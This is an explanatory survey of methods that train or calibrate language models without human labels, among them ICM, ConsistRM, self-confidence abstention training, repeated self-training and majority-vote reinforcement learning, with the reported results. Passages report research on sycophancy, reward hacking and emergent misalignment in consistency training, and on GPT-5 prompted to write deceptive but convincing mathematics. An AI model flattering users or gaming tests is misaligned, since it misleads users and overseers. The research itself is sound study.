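The table shows test accuracy after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on different labels. The GPT-4o labels are majority votes over ten samples for each example. The outside labels are correctness labels for the first two tasks, the writers' recorded gender for the third, and single human judgements for the fourth.

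| Task | Outside labels | GPT-4o votes | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

ICM nearly matched the outside labels on three tasks and beat them on the fourth, where the training labels came from one annotator per example and the test labels came from a vote among four. On the blog post task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so human labels would have been much worse than the model's own.

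Wen and colleagues write that the results seemed too good to be true. They reran the experiment using a file with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code.

### Why it can work on misconceptions

On TruthfulQA's misconceptions, the labels that the pretrained Llama model produced through ICM, using its own probabilities, were almost as useful as the real ones. This is surprising because the model classified only about 60% of the answers correctly without any examples.

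*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show that choosing labels together can change the outcome. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries. Mustard is then more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the most common combination is mayonnaise on both, at 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard with ketchup.

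Similarly, a model might lean towards "true" for each of two superstitions when it sees them separately, but give "false" for both the highest probability when it sees them together. Internet text contains plenty of superstitions, but also articles that debunk them, often several at a time. Once a prompt includes a few claims with debunked ones marked false, the model can recognise the pattern and apply it to the claim that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Cho and colleagues found that probes can separate true from false TruthfulQA answers, which suggests that the model has the information it needs to do this.

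Computing semantic entropy does not involve asking the model whether a claim is a superstition, and a model can repeat a superstition in every sample even when it is able to classify it as one.

Other explanations are possible. The model may have picked up the style differences that Namjoo and colleagues found. It may also have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Wen and colleagues cite the model's poor accuracy without examples as evidence against this, but the evidence is weak because a model may need examples before it uses what it has memorised.

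ICM works better with a stronger model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it fell moderately short of correctness labels on TruthfulQA, while with the 70-billion-parameter model it about matched them. Starting from eight wrong labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy only moderately, because the search can go back and correct them. Wen and colleagues also tested logical consistency without mutual predictability, using an older method that trains a probe. That method reached 63% on TruthfulQA.

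Wen and colleagues took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. The random errors did more harm than ICM's, which seems to contradict the earlier account of label errors. But random errors average out only over many examples, and this test put the examples in a prompt, which fits only a few. Scattered mistakes in a prompt also make the pattern harder to recognise. ICM's mistakes at least follow a pattern the model already has, though this gives the model no reason to correct them later.

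### A preference the model could not know

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and labeled that poem the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The search could not find this rule, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. It could still find labels that predicted each other well, for example by rating poems with vivid imagery as better. The scores would show a developer that the labels were coherent, but not that they were useless for this purpose.

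Sun poems are an artificial case, but many real preferences are also particular to the people who hold them. A company may want its assistant to recommend a repair before a replacement, or to avoid a phrase that its customers dislike. More unlabelled data won't reveal such rules, so somebody has to tell the model about them.

### A reward model without human labels

The largest test used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, then trained an assistant against each for 250,000 episodes. A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded the assistants' replies. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower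 on mathematics and code.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, the reward model trained on ICM labels averaged 79% accuracy, less than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. The gap was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, where most of the reward models did little better than chance but the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on the human labels reached 66%. But the ICM reward model was 6% ahead of one trained on only 512 human labels.

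Weaker models benefited more from ICM, although stronger models might be expected to need human labels less. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed the same number of human labels, and Anthropic reported a similar advantage for a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku. Wen and colleagues suggest that good human labels still help on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics, but they expect this benefit to disappear once models are far better than people at the task.

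This experiment needed a faster version of ICM. Unlike the original, when labels contradict each other, it keeps the one the model is most confident about and changes the others to fit. If the model is 95% sure that a wrong answer is true and 80% sure that the right one is, this version labels the wrong answer true and the right one false, so one confident error produces two wrong labels.

### Coherent but false

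A set of labels can be coherent without being true. For example, labels based on what most people believe are as consistent as labels based on what is true. ICM's formula doesn't check labels against the facts, so the labels it selects depend on which pattern is easier for the model to follow.

Suppose 100 claims can be labelled either by truth or by popular belief. If the model gives each truthful label a probability of 0.95 when it sees the other truthful labels, their mutual predictability is 100 × ln 0.95, or about −5.1. If it gives each popular-belief label 0.90 in the same way, the total is about −10.5, so the truthful labels score higher. If the two probabilities were swapped, the misconceptions would score higher by the same margin, and ICM would favour them.

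Qiu and colleagues reply that the search starts from the large amount of knowledge the model gained in pretraining. Most false sets of labels conflict with that knowledge and are therefore less coherent. They add that models that reason better will detect subtler contradictions. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the true set of labels.

An experiment with deceptive mathematics offers some support. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to difficult problems and convincing but wrong ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much considering related solutions together raised their probability. A false step has to fit with everything around it, so it was harder to hide when there was more to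 compare it with. However, GPT-5 was prompted to deceive, so the result may not apply to a model's sincere mistakes.

The reply is strongest for falsehoods that conflict with many other claims. If a model labels Sydney the capital of Australia, that label conflicts with claims about where parliament sits and why Canberra exists, whereas a wrong birth year for Yo-Yo Ma conflicts with almost nothing. Models tend to get isolated facts like the birth year wrong, and comparing labels does little to expose these errors.

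Their mathematical guarantee also depends on known answers. If a set of labels takes L bits to describe under the model, and N randomly chosen questions have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the set's accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

More coherent labels take fewer bits, so their bound is tighter. For a set that takes 100 bits, with 1,000 known answers and δ at 0.05, the bound is 32 percentage points. With no known answers, the formula gives no guarantee. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining data can serve as the known answers, but their account of when optimising coherence alone is enough is a conjecture. They also acknowledge that their main theorem concerns a worst-case bound and doesn't show that coherence works better in practice than other methods.

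*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises a related worry, that a dataset may contain a feature that is more salient to the model than truth and that people can't detect. The researchers tested this by adding such features to mathematics problems. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that an obvious remedy, training on easy examples whose answers people know, doesn't work very well when the hard examples differ too much from the easy ones.

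### A reward for confident tokens

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) trains reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. The model judges each pair eight times. The method adds the average verdict, between −1 and 1, to the average of the labels the pair received earlier in training, and uses the sign of the total as the new pseudo-label. The model receives a reward for judgements that match this label and a small bonus for critiques that resemble its other critiques of the same pair.

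Liang and colleagues then replaced the bonus for similar critiques with one for confident tokens. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 68.2% to 65.4%, below the 66.7% reached with no critique bonus. Nearly all of the drop was on JudgeBench, which counts a verdict only if it is correct with the two answers in either order. Liang and colleagues think the reward pushed the model towards confident but wrong tokens and made its outputs more alike. This is plausible, but they don't report measuring it directly.

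With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method averaged 73.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for reinforcement learning on human labels. The accuracy of its pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training. Removing the remaining wrong labels and training again made almost no difference (73.3%), so errors at that rate seem to have been fairly harmless.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times. This probably made the task harder, because the pairs that the model judged wrongly all eight times stayed in the data.

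Including earlier labels made training more stable, and leaving them out lowered the average score by about 3 points, but including them also makes a wrong label harder to change. If the first label for a pair is wrong, the stored average is 1 in the wrong direction. Even if all eight new judgements are right, they add only 1 in the right direction, so the total is 0 and the pair gets no label. On the next pass, at least seven of the eight judgements must be right to reverse the original label. Training made only four passes, so a confident error at the start had a good chance of remaining.

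### How optimisation magnifies errors

A reward model with a few wrong labels can do more damage than its error rate suggests, because training moves the other model towards whatever scores highest. DPO and most reinforcement learning for language models maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training satisfies

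new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

Suppose a model gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951 in 2% of its answers and as 1955 in the rest, and a reward model scores the wrong year 1 point higher. Training with β at 1 raises the wrong year to about 5% of answers, while training with β at 0.2 raises it to 75%. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty allows training to amplify it much more.

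Random errors in the preference labels are less dangerous here, because a reward model trained on enough pairs will still learn to score 1955 higher. When labels come from a model's confidence, every pair about this birth year may have the wrong answer marked as preferred.

The same thing can happen without a separate reward model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. One method samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average token log-probability. Africa and Mani prove that picking the top-scoring answer makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. For example, if 40% of answers are faulty and these always score highest, the top-scoring answer of three is faulty 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If they always score lowest,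 it is faulty about 6% of the time (0.4³).

Africa and Mani deliberately introduced faults into 108 models and applied seven methods to them. Some of the models were sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with users who were wrong. If a user said the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, such a model would agree, although the answer is 6. Training on the most confident answer reduced sycophancy in only 15% of runs, compared with 25% across all the label-generating methods.

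Other faults became less common. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task, fell in 63% of runs. Emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, fell in 72%. Africa and Mani think sycophancy is harder to remove because it is consistent. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely.

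Selection wasn't the main cause of most of these changes. Faulty answers usually scored about the same as good ones, and keeping a single sample often worked as well as choosing among several. Selection does seem to matter for sycophancy, though. Training on one unselected answer per prompt lowered it by only 0.7 points, while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points. The increase occurred mostly in pretrained models, and instruction-tuned Llama models showed almost none. An outside reward model produced the same pattern, so the problem isn't limited to scores based on a model's own confidence.

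Qiu and colleagues suggest stopping the optimisation early, using fewer examples, or sampling with more randomness. They assume that the developer can measure accuracy while choosing the setting for each remedy. Measuring accuracy again requires some answers checked against an outside source.

What a developer finds by checking answers depends on whether the check comes before or after training. In the birth-year example, an audit of 200 answers before training would find about 4 with the wrong year, which might look acceptable. The same audit after training with the weaker penalty would find about 150. Tian and colleagues had people check answers after training, and the share of correct claims in Llama 1's biographies had risen from 58% to 85%. But those answers came from the model trained on reference pairs, and the researchers did not repeat the check for the model trained on confidence.

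## Fine-tuning a model on its own confident answers

Developers can also train a model directly on its own answers, without preference pairs or a reward model. They ask it a set of questions and use its confident answers as training targets, replacing the answers it was unsure of with "I'm not sure". This could teach the model to stop guessing without anyone looking up the right answers, but it also makes every confident error a training target.

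### Learning to say "I'm not sure"

In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested this on six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote its most probable answer to a question, and the team averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's m tokens:

s = (1/m) Σ ln p(token)

The score s is the mean log probability of the tokens. The team calculated s once, before any training, and ranked the questions by it. The lowest-scoring questions got the target "I'm not sure", and the rest kept the model's own answer.

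For comparison, they trained a second version of each model on correctness labels, with "I'm not sure" as the target wherever the original answer was wrong. They used 700 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA for development and another 700 for testing, and no person, place or other subject appeared in both sets. A separate judge model, Gemma 2 27B, graded the test answers.

Before training, s separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. The table shows the share of answers the models gave that were wrong. The last column is calculated from the other figures and assumes the original models answered every question.

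| Model | Original | Trained on correctness labels | Trained on own confidence | Share of questions answered (own confidence) | Right answers per 100 questions, before and after (own confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 29 → 12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 41 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 56 → 32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24 → 6 |
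| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 34 → 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 42 → 16 |

Both kinds of label cut the error rate by a similar amount. Training the models on their own answers to every question, with no abstentions, had little effect.

Coverage fell after training, to 38% of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B and 8% for Qwen3 1.7B. The confidence labels aren't the only cause, because the team set each threshold to match the coverage of the version trained on correctness labels, which also abstained too often.

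### What the abstentions cost

Out of 100 questions, the original Llama 3.1 8B got about 56 right and 44 wrong. The version trained on its own confidence answered 38, with about 32 right and 6 wrong. Training removed about 38 wrong answers and 24 right ones, or 1.6 wrong answers for each right one.

Asaria and colleagues report a much better ratio, roughly seven useful abstentions to each wasted one. The same calculation gives at most about 4 to 1 for the settings in the table, with Qwen3 1.7B. The 7 to 1 ratio probably comes from a looser threshold, at which the model abstains only when it is very unsure, but the paper doesn't specify the setting.

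The paper's figure for confident errors has the same problem. The paper reports that 39% of all items got a wrong answer, and 36% of all items got a wrong answer that was too confident for the threshold to catch. But at the setting in the table, Llama 3.1 8B answered only about 6% of all questions wrongly. If the 39% and the 7 to 1 ratio both describe that model at a looser threshold, abstaining removed only five or six wrong answers per 100 questions, and about one right answer.

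Whichever setting the figure describes, about nine in ten of the remaining errors were confident. The model presumably made many similar errors on the training questions, and was then trained to repeat those wrong answers.

### No detected difference is not a match

Asaria and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for each error rate. The intervals for the two kinds of label overlapped on all six models. The researchers describe this as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof that the methods are equally good.

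*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a test can fail to find a difference because any difference is negligible, or because the sample is too small or too variable to reveal it. To show equivalence, researchers choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, then test whether the true difference could be larger than that in either direction. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the chosen bounds.

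Suppose a developer would accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered about 266 of the 700 test questions. If the version trained on correctness labels answered as many, the margin for a 90% interval is about

1.645 × √(0.164 × 0.836/266 + 0.149 × 0.851/266) ≈ 0.052

The observed difference was 1.5 points, so the interval runs from about −3.7 to +6.7 points. Correctness labels could plausibly be more than 6 points better, which exceeds the developer's limit. For Qwen3 1.7B, which answered about 56 questions, the margin is around 14 points, so its result provides very little evidence.

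This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. A paired test, which compares the methods question by question, would probably give a narrower interval, and Asaria and colleagues suggest one as a next step. The results are more reassuring across all six models than for any one alone, because the version trained on confidence labels had a slightly lower error rate in five of them. But all the models answered the same test questions, each was trained only once, and any small mismatch in coverage tended to favour the confidence labels. Correctness labels could still have a small advantage on this kind of test, but a large one looks unlikely.

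### Why doubt can stand in for correctness

One reason for the close result is that correctness labels don't reliably teach a model when to abstain. A model that guesses a footballer's birthplace and happens to be right gets the label "right", which teaches it to answer similar questions that it will usually get wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that such lucky guesses, and answers marked wrong for their formatting, make it harder for models to learn which questions they can answer.

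In one experiment, a probe was trained on correctness labels, and only the 25% of questions it classified most clearly were kept. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on these questions raised its combined TriviaQA score, which covers both answering and abstaining well, from 74.4 to 77.1 out of 100. This modest gain suggests noise in correctness labels is a real but limited problem.

Correctness labels can teach a model to abstain on a particular fact that it confidently gets wrong, such as the capital of Australia. Asaria and colleagues tested only on new subjects, where this training could help only if it carried over to other facts. That is a fair test of a general habit of abstaining, but correctness labels should have a larger advantage for a developer who also cares about the questions in the training set.

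In an earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024), Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues found an advantage in taking training labels from the model's own uncertainty. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama 3 8B. If the semantic entropy of those answers was above a threshold, the training target was "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, it was the model's own low-temperature answer, right or wrong.

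They scored models with a distance that penalises both errors and missing right answers. If a model answers a share w of all questions wrongly and a share c correctly, the distance is

√[(w² + (1 − c)²) / 2]

A perfect model scores 0, one that answers every question wrong scores 1, and one that always abstains scores about 0.71. In the table, "same" means the test questions came from the dataset or datasets used in training.

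| Type of answer and test questions | Original model | Correctness labels | Entropy, small grouping model | Entropy, large grouping model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences, same | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.411 | 0.364 |
| Short answers, same | 0.467 | 0.469 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Full sentences, different | 0.425 | 0.438 | 0.432 | 0.406 |
| Short answers, different | 0.525 | 0.508 | 0.482 | 0.473 |

Entropy labels beat correctness labels in every row of the table when a large model grouped the answers by meaning. When the small model did the grouping, training on entropy labels made full-sentence answers worse than the original model's, so grouping errors were harmful.

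The comparison is somewhat biased towards entropy. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine entropy thresholds and picked the best using correctness labels on held-out questions, whereas the correctness-based method had no threshold to adjust. They also used those held-out questions to measure the results in the "same" rows. The "different" rows avoid this second problem, and entropy still did better there, much as Kossen and colleagues' entropy probes did on unfamiliar tasks.

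The abstention training of Asaria and colleagues had mixed results by this distance. Llama 3.2 1B improved from about 0.71 to 0.63, but Llama 3.1 8B worsened from 0.445 to about 0.48 because it lost so many right answers. The distance weights a wrong answer and a missed right answer similarly, but a medical assistant might reasonably abstain more often than the best score would require.

### Confirmation bias

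These experiments labelled the answers once, with the original model. If a developer repeats the process, each new model produces the labels for the next, and later models can be trained on an early mistake as if it were correct. Researchers on image classifiers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo et al., 2019) describes how training on wrong predictions makes a classifier more confident in them and harder to correct.

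In one experiment, classifiers learned to sort small photographs into ten categories from a small set of labelled photographs and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. After each pass through the data, the classifier's predictions became the pseudo-labels for the unlabelled photographs. The basic method had an error rate of 11.4% with 4,000 labelled photographs and 52.4% with 500. The classifier's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

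Two changes reduced the error rate. Blending pairs of photographs and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, cut it from 52.4% to 32.1%. Also including at least 16 labelled photographs in every batch of 100 cut it further, to 13.7%. With only 500 labelled photographs, a batch would otherwise contain about one, and the pseudo-labels would outweigh it.

The more common remedy is a confidence threshold. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a line of image-classification methods, beginning with FixMatch, that discard pseudo-labels whose confidence is below a fixed or adaptive threshold. Thresholding removes many mistakes, but it can't remove those the classifier makes with high confidence.

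### Five rounds of self-training

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured how repeated self-training changes a language model's confidence. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions once each, then fine-tuned it on its answers. They repeated this for five rounds in total, using the same questions and the latest model's new answers each time. They did not filter the answers, so the training treated every answer as correct.

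After each round, they tested the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, a change too small to distinguish from noise. (These and the other results are averages over three runs unless noted.)

However, among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident (120 questions), accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so errors rose from 16 to 24. A developer who labelled only these answers true would have 50% more false labels, even though the model's overall accuracy had hardly changed. These error counts are small and varied between runs. But a measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers also fell, from 0.782 to 0.741, and that drop was statistically significant in all three runs.

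The model also became too confident overall. This was hard to see in its raw scores because its average confidence was already 96% before any self-training. The researchers therefore calibrated the starting model by finding a temperature that matched its confidence to its accuracy. That temperature, about 10.5, would lower a confidence of 99.99% to about 71% in a choice between two options. After five rounds of self-training, with the same temperature applied, the model's average confidence was 4.9 percentage points above its accuracy.

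### Why exact samples cancel out

Sumit and colleagues point out that training a model on its own answers doesn't make it more confident if the answers are exact samples, drawn with the same probabilities that the model gives them.

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3. The size of a training step depends on how much probability the sampled answer still lacks. A "Sydney" sample pushes the model's score for Sydney up by 0.3 units, and a "Canberra" sample pushes it down by 0.7. Since Sydney comes up 70% of the time, the average push is

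0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same cancellation occurs with any number of answers. If ∇ denotes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of a training step, the average step over all answers y is

Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because the gradient of ln p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). The last holds because probabilities sum to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

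This argument holds whichever city is the capital. On average, training on exact samples neither strengthens nor corrects the error. Individual training steps still change the model at random, so the argument rules out only systematic drift.

Two ordinary features of the training loop broke this balance. One was truncated sampling with top-p set to 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95% and discards the rest. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.96 and "Canberra" 0.04, exact sampling gives Canberra about 4 times in 100, but top-p never does, so every training step makes Sydney more probable. As the model becomes more confident, its training data becomes less varied, which makes it more confident still. At the start, 73% of the tokens were so probable that top-p left no alternative, and after five rounds 90% were.

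The other feature was that the model trained twice on the single answer sampled for each question. Suppose that answer is "Sydney" and the first pass raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.8. A fresh sample would now be "Canberra" 20% of the time, so training on fresh samples would, on average, push the probability neither up nor down. But the dataset still contains only "Sydney", so the second pass raises its probability again. If the sampled answer had been "Canberra", the second pass would have pushed towards Canberra instead. Over 3,000 questions, the model becomes more confident in whichever answers it drew.

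The researchers measured the two effects by tracking the entropy of the model's predictions for each token as it wrote its training answers. In the standard loop, entropy fell from 0.293 nats in the first set of answers to 0.117 nats in the fifth.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling (one run) | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers | 88.1% |
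| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling (one run) | 100.3% |

Repetition was the larger cause of the entropy loss. Training twice on half the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but entropy fell about twice as much per round. The benefit of a single pass therefore can't come only from taking fewer steps. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the argument, though this was tested in only one run.

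In that run, the model ended up underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice questions, so flat entropy on the training answers didn't guarantee calibrated confidence elsewhere.

The argument also applies to the abstention experiments. Asaria and colleagues trained models on their most probable answers, which is the most extreme form of truncation. When a model gives Sydney 70% and Canberra 30%, its target is always "Sydney", so no training example raises the probability of "Canberra". They didn't report how this affected the models' confidence in the answers they kept, but that confidence should have increased.

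Filtering by confidence should make the drift worse, since it selects the answers that already have the least entropy. When Sumit and colleagues trained a model on the more confident half of each round's answers, it ended up 4.6 points overconfident. Training on a random half left it almost perfectly calibrated on average. They tested the filter in only one run and describe the result as a warning.

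### When a model's own answers help

Training on unchecked answers can still improve a model. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive the same zero-gradient result, then deliberately avoid it by sampling with an adjusted temperature and truncation. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned the model on the solutions without running or checking them. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's success rate on a coding benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

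Correct solutions can't explain most of that gain. In an extreme test with a high temperature and no truncation, about 62% of the samples contained no usable code, yet the success rate still rose to 48.1%. Zhang and colleagues think the benefit comes from changing the model's probabilities. At many points in a program only one token is sensible, and training on truncated samples lowers the probability of the unlikely ones, which are mostly mistakes. When the model has a misconception, truncation may discard the first word of the right answer, as it did with "Canberra" in the example.

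Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got a different result on coding. Training Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse than before. They used other sampling settings and problems, which may account for the disagreement. Their solution was to have the model check its own work in three ways and keep a solution only if every judgement was favourable. In mathematics, the best setting used eight solutions per problem and five judgements for each check. Accuracy rose by 10.0 points on one competition, AIME, and by 6.7 on another, HMMT. (The 16.7 points in the abstract equal the sum of these two gains.)

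This is a strong result for labels that come entirely from the model, though the researchers used benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Requiring 15 favourable judgements removes a wrong solution if the model detects the mistake even once, but not if the model never detects it.

Agreement between samples is a weaker filter. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) sampled seven answers to each question from a small model that reads images and text. The researchers trained the model on answers with more than half the votes as pseudo-labels and repeated the process, but accuracy fell. They suspect that the seven answers were too alike, so each round reinforced the model's early mistakes.

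### Recalibrating without labels

If self-training mainly makes a model too confident across all questions, a developer may be able to reverse this by changing the temperature. After each round, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. This step requires no labels, but the initial calibration did, so a developer needs to collect labels once rather than every round.

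The table shows results after five rounds for the standard loop and several variations. Focal loss is a training penalty that gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. In the last row, the dataset's reference answers replaced half of the model's own.

| Training | Accuracy, most confident fifth | AUROC | Calibration error, original temperature | Calibration error, label-free temperature |
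|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.7% | 0.711 | 0.074 | – |
| Standard loop | 80.0% | 0.704 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass per round | 84.4% | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Focal loss | 90.8% | 0.742 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 88.3% | 0.742 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 88.1% | 0.720 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

The label-free temperature worked well where confidence had changed a lot. For every row, it came within 0.010 of a temperature fitted on correctness labels. It also cut calibration error from 0.247 to 0.057 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers. It made no visible difference in the standard loop, because five rounds had not yet changed the model enough for the old temperature to do much harm.

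Changing the temperature can't change which option the model prefers, so every wrong answer stays wrong. It also barely changes which questions the model is most confident about. After recalibration, the standard loop's AUROC was 0.699, about the same as before. A developer who labels answers as true when their confidence exceeds a fixed cutoff, such as 0.7, would benefit because the cutoff would mean roughly the same thing in each round. A developer who accepts the most confident fifth of answers would still have about 24 errors among 120.

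Combining the two kinds of remedy worked better. Focal loss improved the ranking but left the model 13 points underconfident, and the label-free temperature corrected most of that while preserving the better ranking. This comparison used one small model and one set of 600 questions, and the researchers couldn't tell whether focal loss helped more than training less would have.

Matching entropy also assumes that the model is still about as accurate as it was at the start, which was true here. If self-training had lowered accuracy from 57% to 45%, the method would still have restored the original level of confidence, leaving the model about 12 points overconfident, and nobody would have noticed without correctness labels.

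A related method handles changes in accuracy somewhat better. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts an assistant's temperature so that its confidence matches that of a pretrained model, which is usually better calibrated. The method uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer. When they disagree, the pretrained model's confidence is about a different answer. With two options, for example, it might give the assistant's choice only 30%. No temperature can lower the assistant's confidence in its own choice below 50%, so fitting to such questions would keep raising the temperature.

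This cut the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% reached with correctness labels. But if both models choose Sydney, the question stays in the calibration set and the pretrained model's confidence in Sydney becomes the target.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's own sampled answers as the training target. The resulting confidence scores tracked accuracy closely, while token probabilities were consistently too high. However, agreement can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample.

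How often to recalibrate is less clear. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers, and found that calibration error tended to grow over the rounds. Most of their tests used prompts alone, so a model can become overconfident this way even when its weights don't change. They recommend recalibrating after every round in their abstract, but report in their introduction that recalibrating once at the end gave the lowest calibration error. Both schedules used a calibration method that learns from correctness labels.

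## Reinforcement learning on the majority answer

A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own answers collects them before each round of training. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training, so each update also changes the answers that supply the next labels. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined reinforcement learning with majority voting and called the method test-time reinforcement learning. "Test-time" means the model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

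The model writes 64 solutions to each question. Training uses half of them, and each one that matches the majority answer gets a reward of 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. This makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. If all the solutions agree, every reward equals the average, so the question has no effect on the model.

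Training on the majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. When Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on the true answers to MATH-500, its accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as when they trained it on the majority answers.

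A model trained on its own votes can become more accurate than the votes it started with. On AMC, another mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes. The votes improved during training, and practice on one problem can help with others.

### How each round sharpens the model

He and colleagues worked out what a round of this training does to a single question. As in the earlier birth-year example, the ideal result multiplies an answer's odds by e^(difference in reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Here each round starts from the current model. The majority answer earns 1 more than any other, so its share goes from p to p′, where

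p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, which is 2 when β is about 1.44. A wrong answer that the model gives 60% of the time has odds of 3 to 2. Three rounds raise those odds to 3 to 1, 6 to 1 and then 12 to 1, so the answer's share rises to 75%, 86% and then 92%. If the right answer had the other 40%, it falls to 8%. A right answer that started at 60% would gain in the same way, because the formula doesn't depend on correctness.

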